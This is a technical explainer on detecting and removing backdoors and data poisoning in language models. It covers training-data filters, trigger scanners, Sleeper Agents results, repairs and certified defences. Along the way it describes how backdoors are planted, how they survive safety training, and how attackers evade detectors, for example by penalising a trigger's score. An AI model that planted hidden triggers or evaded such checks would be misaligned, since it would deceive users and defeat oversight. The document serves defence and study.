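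A high-loss filter relies on poisoned examples being hard for the model to fit because their labels don't match their content. Wu and colleagues trained models on the poisoned data for two passes and then ranked the examples by loss. The chance that a poisoned example ranked as more suspicious than a clean one was 2.9% for the multiple-choice questions and 0% for the other two tasks, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

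In the simple backdoor model from earlier, learning the trigger cuts the loss on a falsely labelled outage report from 3.05 to about 0.05. A loss filter run after training would therefore rank the poisoned tickets among those with the lowest loss in the dataset. Running the filter before training would probably catch these tickets, along with many accidental labelling errors, but it would miss clean-label poison because those labels fit the text.

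Wu and colleagues point out that flagging the lowest scores instead might work. However, a team that doesn't know what attack it faces can't tell which end of the ranking to check, and checking both ends doubles the false alarms. Very low loss is also common in harmless data, such as automatic error reports with identical text. The researchers ran each setup only once, but the gaps on the last two tasks are so wide that chance is unlikely to explain them.

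### Outliers in the model's internal representations

Each layer of a model turns an example into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Examples that the model treats alike have similar representations. If the model has learned to react strongly to a trigger, the representations of triggered examples should differ from those of other examples with the same label, even if the text or image looks normal.

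Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record each one's representation from a late layer.
3. Subtract the group's average from each representation.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.
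5. Score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction, squared.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, taking one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
7. Repeat for every label, then train a new model from scratch on what is left.

Suppose ten tickets are labelled "routine", two of them are poisoned, and each representation has only two numbers. The first number is 1 for half of the tickets and −1 for the rest, depending on the subject. The second is 0 for the eight clean tickets and 5 for the two poisoned ones, because the model has learned the trigger. The average of the second number is 1, so subtracting it leaves −1 for the clean tickets and 4 for the poisoned ones. The squares of these new values add up to 40 and those of the first number to 10, so the tickets vary most in the second number. Squaring each ticket's new second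 number gives a score of 1 for each clean ticket and 16 for each poisoned one. If the team expects at most two poisoned tickets, the method removes three tickets, the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

Now suppose the model reacts more weakly, so that the second number is 1 for the poisoned tickets instead of 5. Its squares add up to only 1.6, so the tickets vary most by subject. Every ticket then scores 1, so the filter can't tell the poisoned ones from the rest.

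Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups almost completely if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the two $\mu$ terms are the groups' average representations, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples under that label. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, the averages must be about 8$\sigma$ apart. With 50 poisoned tickets among 8,000 labelled "routine", they must be about 31$\sigma$ apart. The method can work at smaller distances, and the researchers didn't look for the smallest constant that would do, but the trend is unwelcome. For the same number of poisoned examples, the larger the dataset, the more they have to stand out for this guarantee to apply.

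The method worked well in its first tests, on small photographs with 5,000 clean images per category. The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one category, and the filter often removed all of them. After retraining, the attack success rate was usually within a percentage point of a clean model's.

Those poisoned images had wrong labels and visible triggers. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the filter on poisoned images that looked like ordinary members of their category. The researchers gave the filter the name of the poisoned category and let it flag 135 images out of 800. Of those 800, 100 were poisoned. The filter found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of categories, and almost half of them in its best result.

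*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that work with program code. Every attack the researchers set up succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the examples were poisoned. At a support desk, the method could screen the category labels, but written replies have no fixed labels to group by. The team would also have to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples before running it.

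### Clustering

Clustering filters group examples by similarity and treat a small, separate group as suspect. They rely on poisoned examples resembling each other more than they resemble clean ones. CUBE (2022) trains a small model on the data and groups the examples by that model's representations of them. GraCeFul (2025) groups examples by their gradients, which determine how each example changes the model's parameters during training.

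Zhao and colleagues compared both filters on the same four question-answering datasets, using four attacks and a poison rate of 10%. CUBE caught 98% to 100% of the poison but, judging by its published scores, it also flagged between 9% and 48% of the clean examples. GraCeFul caught 89% to 100% and flagged no clean examples in any of the 16 tests.

GraCeFul looks excellent on poisoned data, but when Zhao and colleagues ran it on data with no poison, it discarded 21% of the examples on average, and nearly half of one dataset. CUBE discarded 27% on average. Clean data also contains distinct groups, so a program that looks for a separate group is likely to find one. Support tickets contain many such groups, including automatic error reports, replies to templates and complaints written in capital letters.

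Both filters also performed poorly when very little of the data was poisoned, when most of it was, or when there were few examples of any kind. The invented team has enough examples for clustering, but 50 poisoned tickets would be only 0.5% of them.

### GradSentry and gradient-based scores

GradSentry, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also uses gradients but scores each example separately. For one example, the gradient of the model's last layer is a large table of numbers. Singular value decomposition splits this table into separate directions, each with a strength. GradSentry keeps the 16 strongest and measures how evenly the total strength is spread among them. If the strengths are $s_1$ to $s_{16}$ and $p_j$ is each one's share of their sum, the score is

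$$-\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j$$

The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates and reaches 1 if all are equally strong. With four directions (and $\ln 4$ in place of $\ln 16$), strengths of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 0.12, and strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 0.92. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly strengthens what the model already does, so its gradient points mainly one way. They argue that a poisoned example trains the model on the normal task and the link to the trigger at the same time, which spreads the gradient out.

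GradSentry then looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and sets its cut-off in the valley between them. If it can't find two peaks, it uses 0.7. That default won't suit every team, because the best cut-off ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82, depending on the model and dataset.

The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests, and the backdoors no longer worked after training on the remaining data. Judging by its F1 scores, which combine the share of poison caught with the share of flags that are right, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean examples on three datasets and 8% to 10% on the fourth, WebQA. On data with no poison, it kept 97.2% of the examples on average and 89.4% on WebQA. At those rates, a team filtering 10,000 clean tickets would lose about 280 to 1,060 of them for no benefit. Scoring the tickets would take three to eight minutes at the reported speed, though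 the researchers used graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory.

GradSentry's results are the best of any text filter described here, but they may not carry over to ticket sorting. In every test, the poisoned answer contained the same added phrase and link. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token that counts towards the loss, so a short answer produces few terms, while a longer one can spread the gradient's strength over more directions. GradSentry may therefore be reacting partly to the added length. This is an inference from the formula, and no test separates the effect of length from that of the poison itself. An attacker who only changes "urgent" to "routine" adds no length. The lowest poison rate tested was also 1%, which would mean 100 tickets for the invented team.

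### A language model as judge

A language model can read each example and judge whether it belongs in the training data. This can only work if the harm is visible in the example. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same written criteria that people had used to find defects in Poison Fountain's output. They measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The human annotators scored 0.92 among themselves, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

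Those examples contained mistakes, but Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested poison made of ordinary, well-written exchanges about mathematics. Their attacker is a user whose conversations become training data and who wants the finished model to reveal other users' questions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of training questions that the researchers could recover almost word for word from one model rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. Training the model only on the replies reduced this kind of leakage, but in most setups the poison still increased it. A support-desk system that learns from user feedback has the same exposure, and its tickets may contain names and account details.

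Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tried to find the poisoned ones. They used three programs that detect unusual text and ran each on the questions, the replies, and both together. Five of the nine combinations found no poison at all. The best one, a detector called CVDD applied to the replies, found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another combination found 40% of the poisoned examples, but only 2% of those it flagged were poisoned.

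A language model also judged each example for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities. It flagged 4% of the poisoned examples. Its precision implies that it also flagged between 4% and 5% of the benign ones, so its flags were about as useful as random ones.

### Looking for repeated patterns

TraceGuard, a filter for images paired with text, looks for patterns that poisoned examples share. A small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so they should have something in common, even if each one looks normal. For each image, the filter finds similar images and checks whether their texts are similar too. It also counts short phrases that recur across the dataset, and flags examples that rank high on several of these measures.

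Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard caught 98.4% of the poison on average, with a false positive rate of 5.4%. A filter that uses general image-and-text models to look for mismatched pairs caught 46.9%, with a false positive rate of 23.0%. The table shows these figures alongside the text results. Some of the false positive rates are calculated from other published scores.

| Filter | Tested on | Recall | False positive rate |
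|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Wu and colleagues) | Three text tasks | 0–2.8% | Up to 5% |
| CUBE (Zhao and colleagues) | Question answering | 98–100% | 9–48% |
| GraCeFul (Zhao and colleagues) | Question answering | 89–100% | 0%, but 21% with no poison |
| GradSentry (Zhao and colleagues) | Question answering | 100% | Below 1% on three datasets, 8–10% on one |
| CVDD on replies (Furukawa and Oprea) | Mathematics | 39% | About 1% |
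| Language model as judge (Furukawa and Oprea) | Mathematics | 4% | 4–5% |
| TraceGuard | Images with text | 98.4% | 5.4% |

The rows cover different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the filters. A filter's 100% recall is a good reason to choose it only if the team expects the kind of poison used in that test.

TraceGuard needs images, so the invented team can't use it on its tickets, but two of its weaknesses would matter to any small team. When Li, Xiao and colleagues varied the poison rate for one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four rates they tried between 0% and 5%. It also removed 5% to 10% of the data in poison-free datasets from a single source, and 20% of the data in one that mixed several sources. The invented team's data also mixes sources, with four that each have their own style and templates.

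### Whether five leftover examples matter

The filter in the opening example missed five poisoned tickets, which would probably be too few to plant a backdoor in the team's model. Souly and colleagues needed about 20 poisoned examples in their easiest fine-tuning setting, and even Paxton-Fear used ten.

In the worst run Tran and colleagues reported, the filter left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the data, but the attack failed after retraining. Its success rate was 2.0%, compared with 74.2% before filtering and 1.2% for a clean model.

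In one of the attacks on image-and-text models, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, yet the attack success rate hardly changed. TraceGuard had also removed some clean examples. To rule out side effects from that, Li, Xiao and colleagues ran a separate test in which they removed only the poisoned examples it had detected. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they removed all the poison, the rate fell to 1.6%.

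A filter with high recall offers little protection if the attacker supplied far more poison than the attack needed. If a contractor added 500 poisoned tickets instead of 50, a filter with 90% recall would leave 50, which is close to the number that worked in several fine-tuning experiments. Limiting how many examples any one person can supply would make the same filter more effective.

The arithmetic also assumes that the filter misses one poisoned ticket in ten, whatever the attack. Filters often catch nearly all of one attack's examples and almost none of another's. A filter with an average recall of 90% could have caught every example from nine attacks and none from the tenth. If the team faced the tenth attack, all 50 poisoned tickets would stay in the data, and the team could take the 498 false alarms as a sign that the filter was working.

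### Evaluators who know the attack

Researchers who test a filter on poison they planted themselves often use what they know about the poison to set up the filter. Furukawa and Oprea set their detectors to flag 2% of the examples because about 2% were poisoned. The spectral method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, which its inventors knew. TraceGuard's developers, by contrast, kept the same settings for all 19 attacks and didn't give it the poison rate. Attackers usually do better when they know which filter is in use, although GradSentry still caught every poisoned example when its developers tried to evade it.

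A small team can read the flagged tickets and count the false alarms, but it can't count the poisoned tickets that the filter missed. It could add 50 marked examples containing a harmless trigger of its own, check how many the filter flags, and delete them before training. This would measure recall only for that trigger, and recall for another could be very different. If the team finds no poison among the flagged tickets, either the data is clean or the filter doesn't detect the type of poison present.

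## Tests of methods that find or remove a backdoor in a trained model

A data filter needs the training data, which a team that downloads an open-weight model doesn't get. The invented team can read all 10,000 of its own tickets, but for its base model it has only the weights, which it can run and inspect. Researchers have therefore tried to find backdoors in finished models and remove them.

A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malicious software that runs when somebody loads the file. Microsoft treats this as a separate problem and recommends malware scanners as the first line of defence. These scanners look for harmful code, so they can't find behaviour the model has learned.

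### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse (2019), by Bolun Wang and colleagues, is the best-known early method for image classifiers. In a classifier with a backdoor, a small patch is enough to make the classifier put any picture in the attacker's category, while forcing any other category usually takes a much larger change. Neural Cleanse measures the change needed to force each category and looks for one where it is unusually small.

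For each category $y$, a search program takes some clean pictures and looks for a single pattern that makes the classifier answer $y$ on all of them. The pattern has a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to replace, and a filling $\Delta$, which gives their new values. The program minimises

$$\sum_x \text{loss}\big(y,\; f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

where $f$ gives the classifier's answer on the altered picture, $|m|$ is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the program favours small masks.

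Suppose a classifier has ten categories, and the smallest patterns cover 9, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 88, 95 and 101 pixels. The median is 79. The median distance from 79 is 9 pixels, and multiplying it by a standard scaling factor of 1.48 gives a unit of 13.3 pixels. The 9-pixel pattern is 5.2 units below the median, far beyond the usual cut-off of 2, while the 62-pixel pattern is only 1.3 units below. The method therefore flags the first category, and the 9-pixel pattern is the best estimate of the trigger.

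The comparison needs enough categories. If a model sorts tickets only into "urgent" and "routine", the median is halfway between the two sizes. Each size is then always 0.67 units from the median, so the method can never flag either category.

### Why language models are harder to search

A program searching for a trigger in an image can change a pixel slightly and check whether the loss falls. In text, it has to replace one whole token with another. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers.

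A model that writes replies also has no short list of categories to try, so the search may have to guess the attacker's reply as well as the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a search that fixes the trigger's length at 10 and the reply's at 20. It then measures how often the reconstructed trigger produces the reconstructed reply on ordinary prompts.

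*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) searches for the trigger that leads to the most malicious output, so it doesn't have to guess the backdoor's reply. This requires a way to recognise malicious output, but a backdoor that makes a support model answer "routine" produces output that looks harmless.

Searches for hidden triggers have a poor record. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a public contest in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as random sentences would have. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that they knew the bad behaviour and that the trigger had a meaning, such as a particular year. They reconstructed triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

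### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduced the search by getting the model to reveal its own trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
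2. Find strings that recur in the results, and keep those from the largest group of similar texts.
3. Cut the strings into short token sequences, put each in front of a few test prompts, and keep the ten that look most like triggers.
4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, and check whether the replies become unusually alike.

Step 3 combines three signals. The first is attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token when it processes a new one. Backdoored models give the trigger little weight when they process the question's tokens, as if they handled the trigger and the question separately. The second is how improbable the model's normal reply becomes when the candidate is present. The third is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is calculated like GradSentry's score, but from the probabilities of the possible next tokens.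 A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the next token almost certain, so entropy falls.

Step 4 uses questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The scanner scores how similar the replies are, from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

| Model | Parameters | Fixed-reply backdoors found |
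|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Total | | 36 of 41 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to being flagged because an odd phrase about becoming a doctor made its replies very similar. This is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. But false alarms matter less here than they do for data filters, because each flag comes with a candidate trigger that the team can test by adding it to a few prompts.

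The detection rate is harder to generalise. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same fixed reply. The researchers made 39 of them by fine-tuning on a dataset of 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. The fine-tuning attacks described earlier worked with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. A model trained on 90 examples of a trigger may be less likely to reveal it than one trained on 1,300, but the experiments don't test this.

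Backdoors with variable output are harder for the scanner to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained a trigger, and flagged a model if any candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code. They caught five of the six. In four of those they recovered much or all of the trigger, and in the fifth they found an unrelated string that also made the code less secure. They knew to count security flaws, but a team looking for an unknown backdoor would have to guess which behaviour to measure.

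A ready-made ticket classifier with a backdoor could also pass the similarity test. If 80% of test tickets are routine, two picked at random get the same label 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). A trigger that makes every answer "routine" raises this to 100%, a change of only 0.32. The team would need a lower cut-off or mostly urgent test tickets to detect the backdoor.

The scanner did better than two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same models. BAIT found 43% to 92% of the backdoors in three model families and hadn't finished after 24 hours on the Gemma models, which have a large vocabulary. ICLScan found between none and two-thirds of the backdoors, depending on the model family, even when the researchers gave it the attacker's exact reply. Both methods did worse than in their own papers, so Microsoft's scanner could also do worse when other researchers test it on their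 own models.

### One relevant text in 512

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply with a villain's quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They then sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it.

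In Microsoft's experiments, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts for the fixed-reply models, depending on the model family. The difference isn't surprising, because Microsoft's trigger was one fixed string repeated in over a thousand examples, while Haselhorst and colleagues used a tone and a topic that people can express in many ways. They also used a single sampling setting and didn't run the scanner's other steps. Their result is evidence that some backdoors leak very little, but it doesn't give a detection rate for the scanner.

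### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that compares the suspect model with a clean reference model and doesn't depend on memorisation. The reference could be the publisher's original if the suspect model is a copy that somebody else has altered.

The two models will differ in many harmless ways, because fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity on every kind of input. The researchers therefore train the reference to imitate the suspect's internal activity on several thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then give both models new prompts and look for any that still produce different activity in the two models.

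If $h_l$ and $h_l'$ are the suspect's and the reference's representations of a prompt at layer $l$, one version of the score is

$$s = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{h_l \cdot h_l'}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_l'\|}\right)$$

Each term is 0 when the two representations point in the same direction and increases with the angle between them. For example, the two-number representations $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ give $1 - 24/25 = 0.04$.

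The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group sharing a subject or style. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored about three above it. Neither group activated the backdoor, but together they point to both parts of the trigger, Harry Potter and obsession. An auditor could use the highest-scoring groups to decide what to try next.

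The method ranked relevant groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models tested. It scored 0.40 to 0.85 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, while random orderings scored 0.16 to 0.31. It also separated the conditions of a two-part trigger, which required the user to claim a government job and ask about policy.

Both research groups tested the same public Llama 2 model, which has a fixed string as its trigger. Microsoft's scanner recovered the string almost exactly. Activation matching ranked prompts with related words highest, but none of them activated the backdoor, and its ranking score was its lowest among the eight. The scanner therefore seems better suited to fixed strings, and activation matching to triggers with a meaning. When a trigger was an arbitrary string with no related words, activation matching couldn't find it but could still show that something had changed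 how the model handled harmful requests.

Activation matching has no cut-off for declaring a model clean, so its list always has something at the top. Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often a clean model's list would mislead an auditor. They also wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers. A support desk would have to write its own groups, such as formal complaints, tickets about each product and messages from people who claim to be managers, and it could easily leave out the one close to the trigger.

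The ordinary prompts used for matching can also hide a backdoor. If they meet the trigger condition often enough, the reference learns the backdoor too and the difference disappears. A backdoor that activates on long inputs might go undetected because ordinary conversations include many long messages.

For two of the backdoors, the researchers also tried a reference model from a different family instead of the suspect's own base model. The ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the ten highest-ranked groups contained few or no relevant ones. So the method is much more useful for checking an altered copy of a known model than for checking a publisher's original.

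An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to stay close to the reference model. In the one backdoor tested this way, the relevant group became harder to find, dropping from 1st in the ranking to between 9th and 86th. But the trigger then worked only 13% to 48% of the time, instead of every time.

### Reading a trigger from weight changes

Khilar, an independent researcher, looked for triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's to get the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning made. It then asks which token that change affects most. If $x_k$ is the typical internal representation of token $k$, taken from the trusted base model, the effect is

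$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\, x_k\|$$

Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ alone doesn't work, because fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens strongly whatever the training data contains. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78 between their token scores. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean models from the same base and compared each token's score with its normal range:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

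$\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of the token's score across comparisons between clean models. Suppose "invoice" scores 4.0 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its $z$ is 1. A rare word scores only 1.5, but its clean average is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its $z$ is 10 and it goes to the top of the list.

In all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, one of which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The attacker had put a phrase at the start of 12.5% of the training prompts, which is a high poison rate. None of the models in the main tests had more than half a billion parameters, and the invented team's model is more than 15 times as large as the largest of them. According to Khilar's summary, TrojAI's final report concludes that weight analysis works best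 on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

The same scores can be used for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar flagged a model if its highest score exceeded every score in a set of clean models. This wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor in that test. A stranger who uploads a fine-tuned model may not disclose its learning rate, so a team would need the rescaled version.

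Khilar also found an easy way to evade the method. An attacker who adds a penalty on the trigger's score during training can keep the trigger off the top of the list. In tests of two trigger phrases at four penalty strengths, the backdoor still worked every time and the attack did not reduce accuracy. There are also proofs that an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection.

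### Probes on internal activity

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried a simpler approach using probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, usually by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer. To build one, a researcher records the activity for two contrasting sets of prompts and finds a direction that separates them. Activity far along that direction counts as a warning. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe these probes as accurate at separating normal from backdoored behaviour, but note that testing a model this way requires prompts that activate the backdoor.

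A team could avoid that problem by running a probe on every ticket while the model is in use. The attacker would then supply the trigger, and the team could hold any ticket flagged by the probe until a person had read it. The probe would detect an attack only as it happened, and the team would have to build it without knowing whether it responds to the right behaviour.

A probe that detects a trigger also doesn't show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some of the internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly had no control over the language switch, but suppressing other features stopped it. The researchers could make this comparison because they already knew the trigger.

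### What each method requires

Access to the weights rules out models that a team can use only through a company's online service. The other requirements vary more.

| Method | Clean reference needed | Computing power | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean test inputs, no reference model | One search per category | Moderate, for classifiers with many categories |
| Microsoft's scanner | None | Enough to run the model; no extra training | Moderate: adapt the published steps and choose what to measure |
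| Activation matching | One clean model, preferably the suspect's own base | One full fine-tuning run per suspect | High: write good test groups and interpret the ranking |
| Weight changes | The base model and about six clean fine-tunes | Several fine-tuning runs, then a short scan | High, and untested at 8 billion parameters |
| Activity probe | Contrasting prompts with known behaviour | Little beyond running the model | High: choose the contrast and set a cut-off |

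For a model with 8 billion parameters, the scanner needs about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory for the weights, plus some working space. Full fine-tuning with a standard training method takes around 128 gigabytes, because each parameter needs about 16 bytes for its value, its gradient and the optimiser's records. The team would have to rent hardware for activation matching, but probably not for long, since all the experiments by Haselhorst and colleagues took tens of GPU-hours in total.

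The scanner is the most practical of these methods for a small team, and the only one with a published false-alarm test on models of about the right size. The team would still have to turn a research method into a working check. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The safety training that most commercial models receive before release may not remove a backdoor. The main evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers planted backdoors that made models produce either a hostile sentence or insecure code. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to repeat it. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training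 also made them harder to detect, because the models became better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar prompts.

In the simple backdoor model from earlier, only examples that contain the trigger change the trigger's weight, so safety training without the trigger doesn't change the backdoor. The model also already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so training on them has little to correct. In a real model, this training can still damage the backdoor, but only as a side effect.

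Later experiments suggest that whether a backdoor survives depends on how it was planted and how much clean training follows. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor by training on 100,000 clean examples, while the system-prompt backdoor planted by Wen and colleagues still worked in about 40% of cases after fine-tuning on another task. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it always will. Its researchers also controlled the whole training process, so they had more power than someone who slips a few examples into a dataset.

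Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment, whose original design used one year in the prompt to trigger insecure code and another to trigger safe code. Their models still wrote insecure code 40% to 70% of the time when the prompt mentioned neither year. The models had learned a separate trigger for each kind of code, and ordinary testing could have caught the insecure code without either trigger. The researchers therefore removed the safe-code trigger from their later experiments.

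### Clean fine-tuning, pruning and direct repairs

Clean fine-tuning is the easiest repair to try, since the team already plans to fine-tune the model on its own tickets. Khilar tested one pass of training on clean data with 17 small backdoored models, and the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 99%. The trigger had appeared in a large share of these models' training data, so a weaker backdoor might fade faster, but the team couldn't measure that without knowing the trigger.

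Pruning is meant to remove the part of the network that the backdoor uses. In its simplest form, a program runs clean inputs through the model and deletes the neurons that are hardly ever active, on the assumption that a neuron reserved for the trigger will be among them. But a neuron that responds only to legal threats would also be inactive if the clean sample contained none, and deleting it would make the model worse at handling tickets with such threats.

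The backdoor may also have no separate part to delete. When Khilar restored every weight that the scan had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the backdoor didn't depend on the weights that had revealed the trigger. Further tests located the behaviour in roughly the first eight layers of a 32-layer model, but resetting any four neighbouring layers didn't stop it.

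Repairs work better when they use the trigger. Khilar changed the early layers so that they no longer responded to the token at the top of the list. Across the 17 models, this cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 14%, and 14 models passed every test of safety and normal performance. When the edit used a random token instead, the rate fell only to 65%. Subtracting the bad behaviour as a whole, without using the trigger, cut the rate to 3% but reduced clean accuracy by about 20 points.

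Deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts worked slightly better than editing the weights. On six models, the average attack success rate was 5% with this filter and 10% with the edit, and clean accuracy was 88% with the filter and 86% with the edit. The filter is one line of code, but it has to run everywhere the model does, and it can't handle a trigger based on tone or length because there is no word to delete.

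Some newer methods try to repair the model without being given the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its trigger, which developers can then use in a defence. BEEAR (2024), by Yi Zeng and colleagues, searches for a change to the model's internal representations that produces the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite that change. It requires examples of what the model should and shouldn't do. Both methods add a training project to the team's work, and neither lets the team confirm that an unknown backdoor has gone.

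### When replacement costs less than repair

For the invented team, replacing a suspicious base model would nearly always be easier than repairing it. The team still has its 10,000 examples and its training script, so it can download a model from a publisher it trusts, run the same fine-tuning again and repeat its usual tests. This is perhaps a day or two of work. A repair would take at least as long, would require skills the team may not have, and would leave the team using a model it still had reason to distrust.

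The replacement model has to come from before the backdoor entered. If a stranger altered a known model, the team can use the publisher's original. If an adapter is suspect, the team can remove it and go back to the base model. If the publisher's release is suspect, so are other fine-tuned versions of it, and the team needs a different model family. Replacing the base model doesn't remove poisoned tickets, and training on them again would plant the same backdoor. The team should also avoid using the old model to write training examples for the new one, since those examples could pass on unwanted behaviour.

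Repair makes more sense for an organisation that trained its own model at great expense, or that depends on a specialised model with no equivalent. It might also be worthwhile for the few days a replacement takes to train, if the team knows the trigger and can filter it out.

Until then, the team can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that the harm from a backdoor depends on the system around the model, and that a model on an isolated machine can't send data out by itself. A support model that only drafts replies for a person to approve could still give bad answers, but it couldn't issue a refund or email a customer's details to a stranger.

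## Mathematical results on what can and cannot be guaranteed

Researchers tested the filters, scanners and repairs described so far against particular attacks, and a new attack may behave differently. A proof can cover every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of. Some proofs guarantee that a small amount of poison can't change a model's answer. Others show that certain backdoors are impossible to detect.

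### Deep Partition Aggregation

A certified defence attaches a number to each answer a model gives. The answer provably can't change unless an attacker alters more than that number of training examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a version that works with many kinds of classifier:

1. Use a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of $k$ parts. The rule may depend only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another.
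2. Train a separate model on each part, with fixed random settings, so that the same examples always produce the same model.
3. Give each new input to all the models and take the answer with the most votes.

An attacker who adds or removes one example changes only one part, and so affects at most one vote. The label-noise formula from earlier assumes fixed error rates, but this proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that part's model. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two. When ties go to the current winner, the answer is therefore safe against

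$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the invented team trains 50 models, and 40 of them label a ticket "urgent" while 10 label it "routine". The gap is 30, so switching 15 votes produces a 25–25 tie. The certificate is 15 if the tie rule favours "urgent" and 14 if it favours "routine".

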